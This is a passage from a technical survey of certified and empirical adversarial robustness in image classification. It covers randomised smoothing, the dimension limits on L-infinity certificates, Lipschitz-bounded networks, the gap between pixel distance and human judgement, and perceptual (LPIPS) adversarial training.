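The theorem holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy pictures well. At s = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet picture has a typical length of 194, about 170 times the certified radius of 1.16. Natural pictures are almost never that noisy, so ordinary training does not prepare a network to label such pictures correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on pictures with the same noise level they used for the vote. Training at a different level lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed worse than too much.

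Average performance in noise determines the guarantee for the vote, although it is a poor guide to how well a single prediction withstands an attack.

Training on noise alone still leaves room for improvement. If 70% of the noisy copies are right, the vote is correct, but at s = 0.5 the radius is only 0.26. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Their attack looks for a point x′ in an L2 ball around x that maximises

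− log [ average over the noise of the network's probability for the correct class at x′ + noise ]

PGD follows the gradient of this expression, estimated from a few noise samples. Training then updates the network on noisy copies of the x′ that PGD finds. This focuses training on images where the vote is correct but a shift would change it.

Taking the logarithm after averaging over the noise samples makes the attack target the vote's probabilities. Averaging the logarithms instead gives an attack on the underlying network that withstands noise, and Cohen and colleagues had found that version ineffective. With one noise sample, the attack on the vote was weaker than ordinary PGD on the underlying network, but it kept improving up to about 128 samples.

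The table compares the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing among networks trained at several noise levels.

| L2 radius | ImageNet, noise training | ImageNet, adversarial training of the vote | CIFAR-10, noise training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 56% | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 45% | 22% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 28% | 7% | 18% |

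Pretraining on ImageNet or adding unlabelled pictures raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 to between 62% and 63%. Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training of the underlying network, with and without added noise, and then took a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of each input. Certified accuracy was noticeably lower because that training protects single predictions, which the certificate does not use. The gain therefore came from searching for the worst direction against the smoothed classifier itself, with its predictions averaged over noise.

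Dividing the L2 radii by √d gave certified accuracies of 68.2% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and 38.2% on ImageNet at 1/255, both records for certified defences at the time. The adversarially trained Swin-B of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, a newer and larger network, kept 72.46% accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 under AutoAttack. An unknown part of that gap arises because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound.

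### What the dimension barriers rule out

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms as naturally as Gaussian noise suits L2, but three papers from 2020 found severe limits on this approach for L-infinity.

The most concrete limit concerns noise drawn independently for each pixel from one symmetric, continuous distribution. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered a classifier that only adds up all the pixel values. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by ε · d, while the noise in the sum typically amounts to only s · √d. No certificate that must also hold for this classifier can therefore exceed an L-infinity radius of

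s / (2√2 · √d) · ( 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ )

For the earlier example, with s = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99, p₂ = 0.01 and an ImageNet picture, this upper bound on the radius is 2.3/255. Gaussian noise already certifies a radius of about 0.8/255, so a different distribution of the same strength could improve it by at most a factor of three.

On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues found that the shape of the noise had almost no effect on p₁ at a fixed standard deviation, which suggests that changing the shape does little to make noisy pictures easier to classify. Uniform noise is much worse than Gaussian noise, although it seems a natural match for a cube-shaped ball. The largest L-infinity radius it can guarantee shrinks like 1/d, and for the same picture and noise level it is below 0.003/255.

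In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels. They asked how much noise any distribution needs for a given lead in the vote to guarantee a radius ε for every possible network. The noise clouds around x and x + δ must overlap heavily for each permitted δ, because otherwise some network could tell them apart and change its vote. With d pixels, the corners of the L-infinity ball lie at an L2 distance of ε · √d from its center, and at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions reach that far. The noise must be spread out on this scale along all of them, so the variance of nearly every pixel's noise must grow in proportion to d.

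Blum and colleagues' theorem includes a constant, so it gives a numerical bound. For ImageNet, with a radius of 4/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the root-mean-square noise per pixel must be at least 0.30 times the pixel range. Gaussian noise would have to reach 9.0 times the range. They call the Gaussian method with division by √d almost optimal. That is true of how it scales with d, but at this image size their bound does not rule out a method that needs up to 30 times less noise.

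Neither result limits the radius if the noise can grow with the picture, as it sometimes can. Cohen and colleagues point out that when a picture's width and height double, a network can average each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging halves the noise, so the network tolerates twice as much and the certified L2 radius doubles. Since √d also doubles, the L-infinity radius stays the same. Extra pixels that only repeat information therefore do no harm, much as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with enlarged digits. The stronger noise is a problem when the picture contains detail that it would destroy.

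Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, bound certified accuracy instead of the amount of noise. They conclude that when the input dimension d is large, smoothing cannot achieve non-trivial certified accuracy beyond an L-infinity radius of order 1/√d. Their result covers every noise distribution, including those that vary from image to image, but it applies only to certificates based solely on label probabilities under noise.

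These theorems rule out a way of proving robustness, but networks robust to L-infinity perturbations could still exist, and a certificate that uses more information about the network can avoid this limit. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measured the label probabilities under a second noise distribution. They proved that, under further assumptions, this can certify an L2 radius that grows like √d, which corresponds to an L-infinity radius that does not shrink as d grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead applies the noise in a lower-dimensional space.

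### Different noise for different pixels

Some pixels matter more to a classifier than others, so equal noise may destroy important detail while leaving the background more legible than it needs to be. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each pixel its own noise level. The proof needs only a change of units. If pixel i has noise σᵢ times as strong as in the isotropic case, measuring its change in units of σᵢ makes the noise isotropic again. A perturbation is then safe if

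√( Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < R

This region is an ellipsoid whose half-axis along pixel i has length σᵢ · R, so it extends further along pixels with stronger noise. An attacker limited only by L2 distance can perturb the image along the shortest axis, so the ordinary certified radius is the smallest σᵢ times R.

Hong and colleagues also report a measure based on the ellipsoid's volume, which replaces the smallest σᵢ with the geometric mean of all of them. In high dimensions, the two can differ greatly. Suppose σᵢ = 1 for every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, and one pixel's value is then lowered to 0.01. The geometric mean falls only to 0.9985, but the ordinary radius falls to a hundredth of what it was. An ellipsoid can therefore have a large volume but give almost no protection in some direction. The short axes also probably belong to the pixels that matter most for the classification, because reducing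 the noise there improves accuracy.

Results with one fixed noise pattern for all images support this. Learning a pattern for each dataset raised certified accuracy substantially by the volume measure but only modestly by the ordinary radius. Simple patterns with less noise in the centre and more at the edges improved results by the ordinary radius slightly at best, and on CIFAR-10 they reduced performance.

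The paper's main results come from fitting the noise to each picture. An additional network takes the picture as input and outputs a noise level and a fixed offset for every pixel. On CIFAR-10, at an ordinary L2 radius of 2.25, this gave a certified accuracy of 65%, against 23% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet, it gave 38% against 19% at a radius of 3.5, but its certified accuracy was lower than the best earlier method's at radii up to 1.5.

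These figures apply to a classifier that already has access to the clean picture, not to an ordinary deployed one. The proof requires the same noise and offset for the clean picture and every attacked version of it, and Hong and colleagues compute both from the clean picture. A deployed classifier receives only the attacked picture, so it would compute different noise and the theorem would no longer apply. Hong and colleagues discuss this problem in earlier methods, which had to store noise settings or fix the distribution at some loss of performance. In their own method, they hold the settings fixed during certification, which still requires access to the clean picture.

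The offset could make the advantage very large, because the additional network trains together with the classifier and the offset it computes from the clean picture could carry information about the correct label. No perturbation could then remove that information, since the offset stays fixed. The reported certified accuracy of 70% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 is only about five points below the attack-measured accuracy of the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison. The modest gains from a single noise pattern per dataset better indicate what unequal noise achieves, because an attacker cannot influence that pattern.

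### Building the bound into the network

Randomised smoothing also limits slopes. Salman and colleagues gave a second proof of the certificate, which shows that Φ⁻¹ of the vote's probability for any class changes by at most 1/s per unit of L2 distance, however steep the underlying network is. Another approach is to build a network with a small Lipschitz constant, which needs no noise or sampling.

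With a constant of 1, the Lipschitz guarantee given earlier covers an L2 distance of m/√2, where m is the top score's lead over the second-highest. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lipschitz Thinking*, calculating this distance takes a single pass through the network, whereas certification by voting takes about 100,000 passes. The guarantee also holds with certainty, not just with high probability. Fixing the constant at 1 prevents training from inflating the lead by scaling up all the scores.

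A network's slope is hard to bound without making the network too weak to classify well. Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so that no layer stretches its input much. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues still listed them among approaches whose bounds tend to be very loose for expressive networks. Multiplying the layers' bounds for AlexNet had earlier given a bound of about 790,000.

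Later designs make the layers orthogonal, so that they preserve length in every direction. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that multiplying the layers' bounds becomes useful when every layer has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, because the product no longer combines large stretches that act on different directions. The usual technique computes the weights from other parameters in a way that always produces an orthogonal matrix, and it adds little to the training time.

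These networks were also hard to scale, and for years they performed poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to networks with one to two billion weights. It updates the weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices and replaces convolutions, which are hard to keep orthogonal, with a step that shifts values to neighbouring positions. Its activation function is a variant of the absolute value, which, unlike ReLU, does not discard negative inputs. Its networks have the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and on ImageNet they improve on earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks by up to 8% at an L2 radius of 1.

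*LiST* (2026) notes that certified and attack-measured accuracy bracket the true robust accuracy. This requires both to refer to the same ball. On ImageNet, an L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of about 0.66/255, a sixth of the radius typically used in attacks.

A Lipschitz bound limits the slope in every direction, so a steep direction can't be averaged away. But it applies everywhere in pixel space, including the empty regions between classes where Roth and colleagues argued that a steep slope is harmless. It also sets the same limit on the slope for a change that turns one object into another and for a change of equal length that no one would notice. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has to separate two classes by a lead that grows no faster than the L2 distance between their pictures, even if the pictures differ only in a small detail.

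## Where pixel distance and human judgement disagree

Nearly all the balls, penalties and certificates described so far measure a change to an image by its length in pixel space. This approximates human judgement well only if nearby images show the same thing and distant images look different, and both assumptions fail even for very simple images.

The example image is a white letter F on a black background of 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, drawn with strokes one pixel wide. The stem is nine pixels tall, and each of the two bars extends four pixels to its right. The table shows three ways to alter the image. L0 is the number of pixels that change.

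| Change to the F | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | What a reader sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move it one pixel to the right | 18 | 4.24 | 1 | F |
| Lighten the background from 0 to 0.2 | 767 | 5.54 | 0.2 | F |
| Add a third bar at the foot of the stem | 4 | 2.00 | 1 | E |

In L2, the E is closer to the original than either of the altered Fs. In L-infinity, the F with the lighter background is closer than the E, but the harmlessly shifted F is as far away as the E.

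This criticism of pixel distances is older than the work on adversarial examples. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) examined the most common measure of image quality, mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 distance between two images divided by the number of pixels. They altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways. An even shift in brightness left it looking almost untouched but gave an MSE of 309 on the 0-to-255 scale, a typical change of about 17.6 levels per pixel. Added Gaussian noise gave the same MSE and plainly damaged the image. Moving the picture slightly sideways gave an MSE of about 870, with hardly any visible loss.

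Wang and Bovik trace these failures to four assumptions that MSE shares with all Lp norms, such as L1, L2 and L-infinity. Scrambling the pixels of both pictures in the same way leaves the distance unchanged, as does adding the same error to a different picture. The distance also ignores the signs of the errors and counts all pixels equally. In one demonstration, they added 20 levels to every pixel of a photograph, then made a second copy by randomly adding or subtracting 20 at each pixel. Both copies have an MSE of 400, but they look drastically different. In another demonstration, noise of even strength looked severe on a face and almost vanished in textured areas.

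The structural similarity index (SSIM) is an alternative to pixel distance that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical pictures. It is 0.987 for the brightness shift and 0.576 for the noise, which matches what a viewer sees, but only about 0.40 for the sideways shifts. A variant designed to tolerate small movements gives the sideways shifts 0.933.

### How people label pictures at a fixed distance

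Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small Lp distance is necessary or sufficient for two pictures to look alike. It is not necessary, because their slightly rotated and shifted 32 × 32 photographs look like the originals but lie at least 15.83 from them in L2, more than thirty times the conventional CIFAR-10 radius. They recruited 399 people to test whether a small distance is sufficient.

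Each of three norms had its own study, with participants split into three groups. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a network, and the third saw pictures altered by a similar amount but meant to fool people as well. Each participant labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten labels, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The networks were the adversarially trained ones from Mądry and colleagues.

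A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For the photographs, a gradient attack searched for versions with low SSIM at a fixed pixel distance. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

| Norm and distance | Pictures | Participants | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
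| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for the digits. Participants were almost as confident about the misleading digits as about the unaltered ones (4.19 against 4.47), so they apparently saw a different digit rather than a damaged one. For the photographs, confidence fell from 4.31 to 2.97 in the L2 study and from 4.45 to 3.04 in the L-infinity study, which suggests that many of them had become hard to recognise.

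The distances for the photographs were also large. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the conventional CIFAR-10 radius, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might keep people's labels stable, but note that it could also exclude adversarial examples that people fail to notice.

SSIM can also understate changes that people consider important. In one comparison, a portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95 for similarity to the original, while the original with uniform noise added scored 0.87.

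### Robust networks that miss real changes

A network trained to give the same answer throughout a ball around an image may do so even where the altered image shows something else. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described the general problem, in which a network ignores changes that matter to its task. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attributed this insensitivity partly to the cross-entropy loss. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that training for robustness in an Lp ball makes the problem worse.

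In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured the effect with human labels. They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could resist large perturbations. For each digit, their program slightly rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes to look for a close match. It then moved the original's pixel values towards those of the match as far as the L-infinity limit allowed. In the L0 version, the program grouped the changed pixels into clusters and tried to keep only the clusters needed to turn one digit into another. Successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average.

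Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. The table gives the success rate, followed by how often three networks agreed with people on the digits that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is a defence that converts a digit to black and white and compares it with a learned model of each class.

| Limit on the change | Digits that people relabelled | Ordinary network agrees | PGD-trained network (radius 0.3) agrees | Binary-ABS agrees |
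| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |
| L0 | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |

The defended networks do worse than the undefended one in every row, though the first row is based on only about twenty digits. Binary-ABS had a measured robust accuracy of 60% at a radius of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled digits within that radius. Among networks trained with PGD, a larger training radius improved resistance to ordinary attacks but reduced agreement with people. Even training at 0.2 made a network do worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

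One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, people gave 88% of these digits a new label. This limit allows a white stroke to fade to 0.6 and the black background to rise to 0.4, leaving little of the original digit.

A certificate does not protect against this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered digits at that radius, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, its label matched people's 12% of the time, about the level of guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same, and for many of these digits the label should change.

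### Why no single radius suits every picture

A smaller radius reduces the problem without removing it. For a given picture, let ε* be the distance to the nearest picture that people would label differently. A network robust beyond ε* must mislabel that nearest picture, while one robust only up to ε* can still fail on pictures that are farther away but look the same as the original.

For the letter F, ε* is at most 2 in L2. A network whose output stays the same within a distance of 2 from the F will call the E an F, but the radius would have to be 4.24 to include the shifted F. So no L2 radius is right even for this one picture, and ε* also varies between pictures.

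*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a 7 and a 9 from MNIST only 3.21 apart in L2. A network that labels both correctly cannot keep its answer constant within a radius of more than about 1.6 around both, because the two balls would overlap. Photographs with small objects present a similar problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19, and they describe random noise of the same L2 size as imperceptible.

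A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, one example of each class would be enough to classify any picture by its nearest example. An imperfect distance could still improve on pixel norms, which is the aim of training with learned perceptual distances.

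Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal excessive invariance, because standard test sets lack the images that would expose it. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so a feature that means little for handwriting in general can predict their labels well. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is fairly predictive of an 8, and perturbations of 0.4 hardly affect it. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought networks closer to human labels, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

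The MNIST radii are far larger than those used for photographs, since 0.3 is about 77/255. The experiments therefore don't show that people relabel photographs at 8/255. The problem may arise on CIFAR-10 by 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work that used perturbations of this size to blend one class into another, and some defences were already designed to be robust at that radius.

### Which distortions people notice

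Researchers can also measure which small distortions people can see and compare the result with a model's sensitivities. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) does this using Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observer could recover a picture from noisy responses to it.

Suppose a model converts the pixels into a list of responses, each with independent Gaussian noise of the same strength. The Fisher information matrix is then JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the responses. A distortion of length α along a unit direction u changes the responses by about α‖Ju‖, and an observer can detect it when this change is large enough relative to the noise. The smallest detectable length along an eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue λ is therefore proportional to 1/√λ. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from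 V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to colour, where the detection thresholds around a given colour form an ellipsoid.

For the two-pixel classifier, JᵀJ has 9 and 16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a change to the second pixel should be detectable at three quarters of the size needed for the first.

The eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, called the model's eigen-distortions, are its predictions of which changes of a given length people will find most and least noticeable. Power iteration finds the first. Subtracting the largest eigenvalue from the matrix's diagonal and running power iteration again finds the second. Roth and colleagues' analysis of adversarial training uses the same matrix for a classifier's scores, so their attack finds the direction of the "most noticeable" distortion of those scores.

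Berardino and colleagues computed eigen-distortions, the changes a model predicts people will notice most and least, for six photographs. Participants saw an original and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. The researchers varied the strength of each distortion across 120 trials to find the threshold at which a participant was right 75% of the time. If a model resembles human vision, people should have a much higher threshold for the distortion it predicts to be least noticeable than for the one it predicts to be most noticeable. The model's score is the logarithm of the ratio between these two thresholds, averaged over people and photographs.

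In a test with ten people, the early layers of VGG16, a deep network trained to recognise objects, predicted human thresholds better than its later layers. At deeper layers, the distortions predicted to be most noticeable were easier for people to see, but so, in general, were those predicted to be least noticeable. The deep layers therefore barely respond to some changes that people see easily. This resembles excessive invariance, in a network that had no adversarial training.

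Nineteen people tested models fitted to a public database of human ratings of distorted pictures. A four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with held-out ratings, and a reweighted VGG16 reached 0.84. A model of early vision with only 12 parameters reached 0.82. This smaller model imitates the relay station between the eye and the visual cortex, including local gain control, which divides each response by the average brightness or contrast nearby.

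The eigen-distortions reversed this order. The 12-parameter model predicted human thresholds substantially better than either network. Even a reduced version, which adjusted only for local brightness and had a correlation of 0.74, did better than both networks. The test covered only six photographs, but it shows that a model can match people's ratings of typical distortions and still be wrong about the extreme ones, which matter for defence because attackers search for them.

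Comparing models with eigen-distortions requires two test distortions per model. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, reduced this to two in total for any number of models. They choose the pair of distortions for which the log ratio of a model's sensitivities to the two varies most between models.

Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was consistently more sensitive to changes in textured areas and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth ones. This difference remained after training on pictures with altered textures. Adversarial training had a larger effect than architecture. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and to shading around edges, which fits the edge-following gradients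 of the robust Swin-B networks. Feather and colleagues did not measure human thresholds for these distortions, so their results don't establish that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision, though experiments on what people report seeing give some evidence that it does.

### Perturbations that change what people report

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on images perturbed to fool ten networks at once. The networks received images blurred towards the edges to match what the eye sees. Participants saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, then masking patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32/255, a visible amount. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding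 it.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and report an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points over this control. In a further test by Elsayed and colleagues, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the target class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than degrade the picture. Without a time limit, the perturbations generally did not change people's answers.

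Veerabadran and colleagues found that people still leaned slightly towards the networks' choice when the perturbations were weaker and viewing time was unlimited. The 389 participants chose between two copies of an image, with perturbations of 2/255, and picked the one perturbed towards the class in question 52% of the time. The difference from chance (50%) is statistically reliable, but a network that had played no part in making the perturbations picked that copy 85.3% of the time.

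Researchers disagree about how far people share networks' mistakes on other kinds of adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could predict the labels networks gave to a wide range of images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found only weak agreement, which dropped to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and the available answers. Many of those images were synthetic or conspicuously altered, so the dispute has limited bearing on small perturbations of photographs.

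Perturbations made with robust networks have a far larger effect on human judgement. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people ImageNet pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. They estimate that people's answers withstand random perturbations up to an L2 length of about 30. Perturbations of that length made with an ordinary ResNet-50 also had little effect. But with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

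The result shows that human vision, like a network, can tolerate random noise and still be sensitive to a chosen perturbation of the same length. It does not show that people are vulnerable at the conventional ImageNet radius of 4/255, because a length of 30 is about five times the longest perturbation that radius allows. The argument about excessive invariance also applies to photographs, since a network that gave the same answer throughout an L2 ball of radius 30 would contradict most people on many of the pictures inside it.

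The contrast between the two ResNet-50s suggests that adversarial training aligns a network's sensitive directions more closely with those of people, even though the perturbation ball used in training treats all pixels alike. The match is incomplete, since people typically needed perturbations about twice as strong to be disrupted as much as a second robust network. Training at a radius of 1 gave a poorer match with people than training at 3, and training at 10 produced perturbations that were less effective on people at a given length.

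People also disagree with one another about how to label some images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images generated on the boundaries between a network's classes to bring out these differences. When two people label such an image differently, the distance ε* to the nearest change of label can also differ between them.

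## Training against perturbations measured by a perceptual distance

No single L2 or L-infinity radius matches human judgement on every picture, and enlarging the ball does not compensate for its shape. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. They tested the networks with six attacks not used in training: L1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. A network's score against an attack, taken over six strengths, is its accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. Raising the L-infinity training radius from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average score against the six unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8.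 L2 training did better on the unseen attacks, with a best average of 50.7.

Another option is to replace the ball with the set of pictures that people find similar to the original. Since nobody can ask people at every training step, this requires a formula that predicts their judgments of similarity.

### A distance fitted to human choices

The most widely used formula is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It passes both pictures through a network trained for another task, usually classification, and compares what happens inside. At each position in a layer, the network computes a list of values called channels. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, multiplies each channel by a weight, and takes the squared Euclidean distance between the two pictures'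 lists. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (average over positions in layer l of ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗ − yₗ′)‖²)

Here yₗ and yₗ′ are the rescaled lists, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to BAPPS, a dataset of about 484,000 human choices. Each participant saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression, and the output of networks and real image-processing programs. To fit the weights, the researchers trained a small additional network to predict people's choices from each copy's distance to the undistorted patch, and left the original network unchanged. The version based on VGG has only 1,472 weights to fit.

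| Measure | Average agreement with human choices |
| --- | --- |
| L2 | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| AlexNet with random weights | 64.3% |
| Trained AlexNet, all channels equal | 68.9% |
| Trained AlexNet, fitted channel weights | 69.8% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. Humans score only 73.9% because they disagree with each other. If four out of five people choose the same copy, two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time. A formula that always picked the majority's choice would score 80% in that example, so a formula could exceed the human score.

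Most of the improvement over L2 comes from training the network to recognise objects, and the fitted weights add less than a point. Retraining the entire network on the human choices improved agreement on the kinds of distortion in the training data, but on the output of real programs it did worse than fitting only those weights.

### Why the perceptual ball is stretched

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, uses LPIPS without the fitted weights and takes the square root. If φ(x) is the long list of all the rescaled activations, the distance is simply ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖. For a small change δ, this is approximately ‖Jδ‖, where J is the Jacobian of φ at the picture. The allowed changes therefore satisfy

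‖Jδ‖ ≤ ε

This region is an ellipsoid. It extends a distance of ε/σ along a direction that J stretches by a factor of σ, so it permits larger perturbations in directions where the activations respond less. Its axes can point along patterns that involve many pixels, unlike those of the ellipsoids obtained by giving each pixel its own noise level. The ellipsoid also changes from picture to picture, because J does.

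The two-pixel classifier scores "cat" as 3x₁ and "dog" as 4x₂, so "cat" leads by 0.2 on the picture (0.6, 0.4). If φ(x) = (4x₁, x₂), the distance is four times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. With ε = 0.06, the allowed region is then an ellipse that extends 0.015 from the picture along the first axis and 0.06 along the second. Its area equals that of a circle of radius 0.03.

Within the circle, the best attack is (−0.018, 0.024), which cuts the lead to 0.05, so the answer stays "cat". Within the ellipse, the best attack is about (−0.003, 0.059), which changes the answer to "dog" and is about twice as long as any attack the circle allows. The circle's best attack is shorter, but it lies outside the ellipse because its perceptual distance is 0.076. If φ were four times as sensitive to the second pixel instead, no attack in the ellipse would succeed. The classifier's robustness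 therefore depends on how closely the direction it is most sensitive to aligns with the ellipse's long axis.

Real perceptual balls are far more stretched. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (*E-LPIPS*, 2019) estimated the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix of LPIPS around ten photographs, and found that the ratio between them averaged about 112 million. The length of each axis is inversely proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, so the longest axis is roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

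### Searching inside the perceptual ball

Laidlaw and colleagues use a threat model, the set of altered images a defence must withstand, that contains every image within LPIPS distance ε of the original. They compute the distance with either a separate network, such as AlexNet, or the classifier itself.

PGD needs two changes to search this region. Following the gradient g is no longer the best first-order step, because the ellipsoid may be narrow in that direction. The best step of perceptual size η is

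δ = η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖

The matrix JᵀJ is too large to invert, so the attack approximates the solution with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of JᵀJ with vectors. The projection also changes, because the true region is an ellipsoid only for small ε and has no simple formula. The attack uses Newton's method to bring the image back inside the region.

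A second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It maximises

(lead of the best wrong class) − λ · max(0, distance − ε)

and raises λ tenfold whenever the result lies outside the limit, over five rounds. It proved the stronger of the two attacks.

Both attacks are too slow for training. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of LPA, which raises λ from 1 to 10 over a single run and skips the final projection. When the classifier itself is used to compute the distance, ten steps take 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for PGD.

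Without the projection, some training pictures end up outside the stated limit. On CIFAR-10, adding a projection reduced the share of pictures that withstood all four test attacks from 21.9% to 5.8%. Training without the projection, but with a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.5, gave 4.9%. The method's success therefore depends heavily on the size of the region as well as its shape.

### The human study behind the limit

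Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance with the same-or-different test described earlier, collecting about 14,000 answers across seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average AlexNet distance for each attack and strength correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. L2 distance did worse than LPIPS, even when the LPIPS network was untrained.

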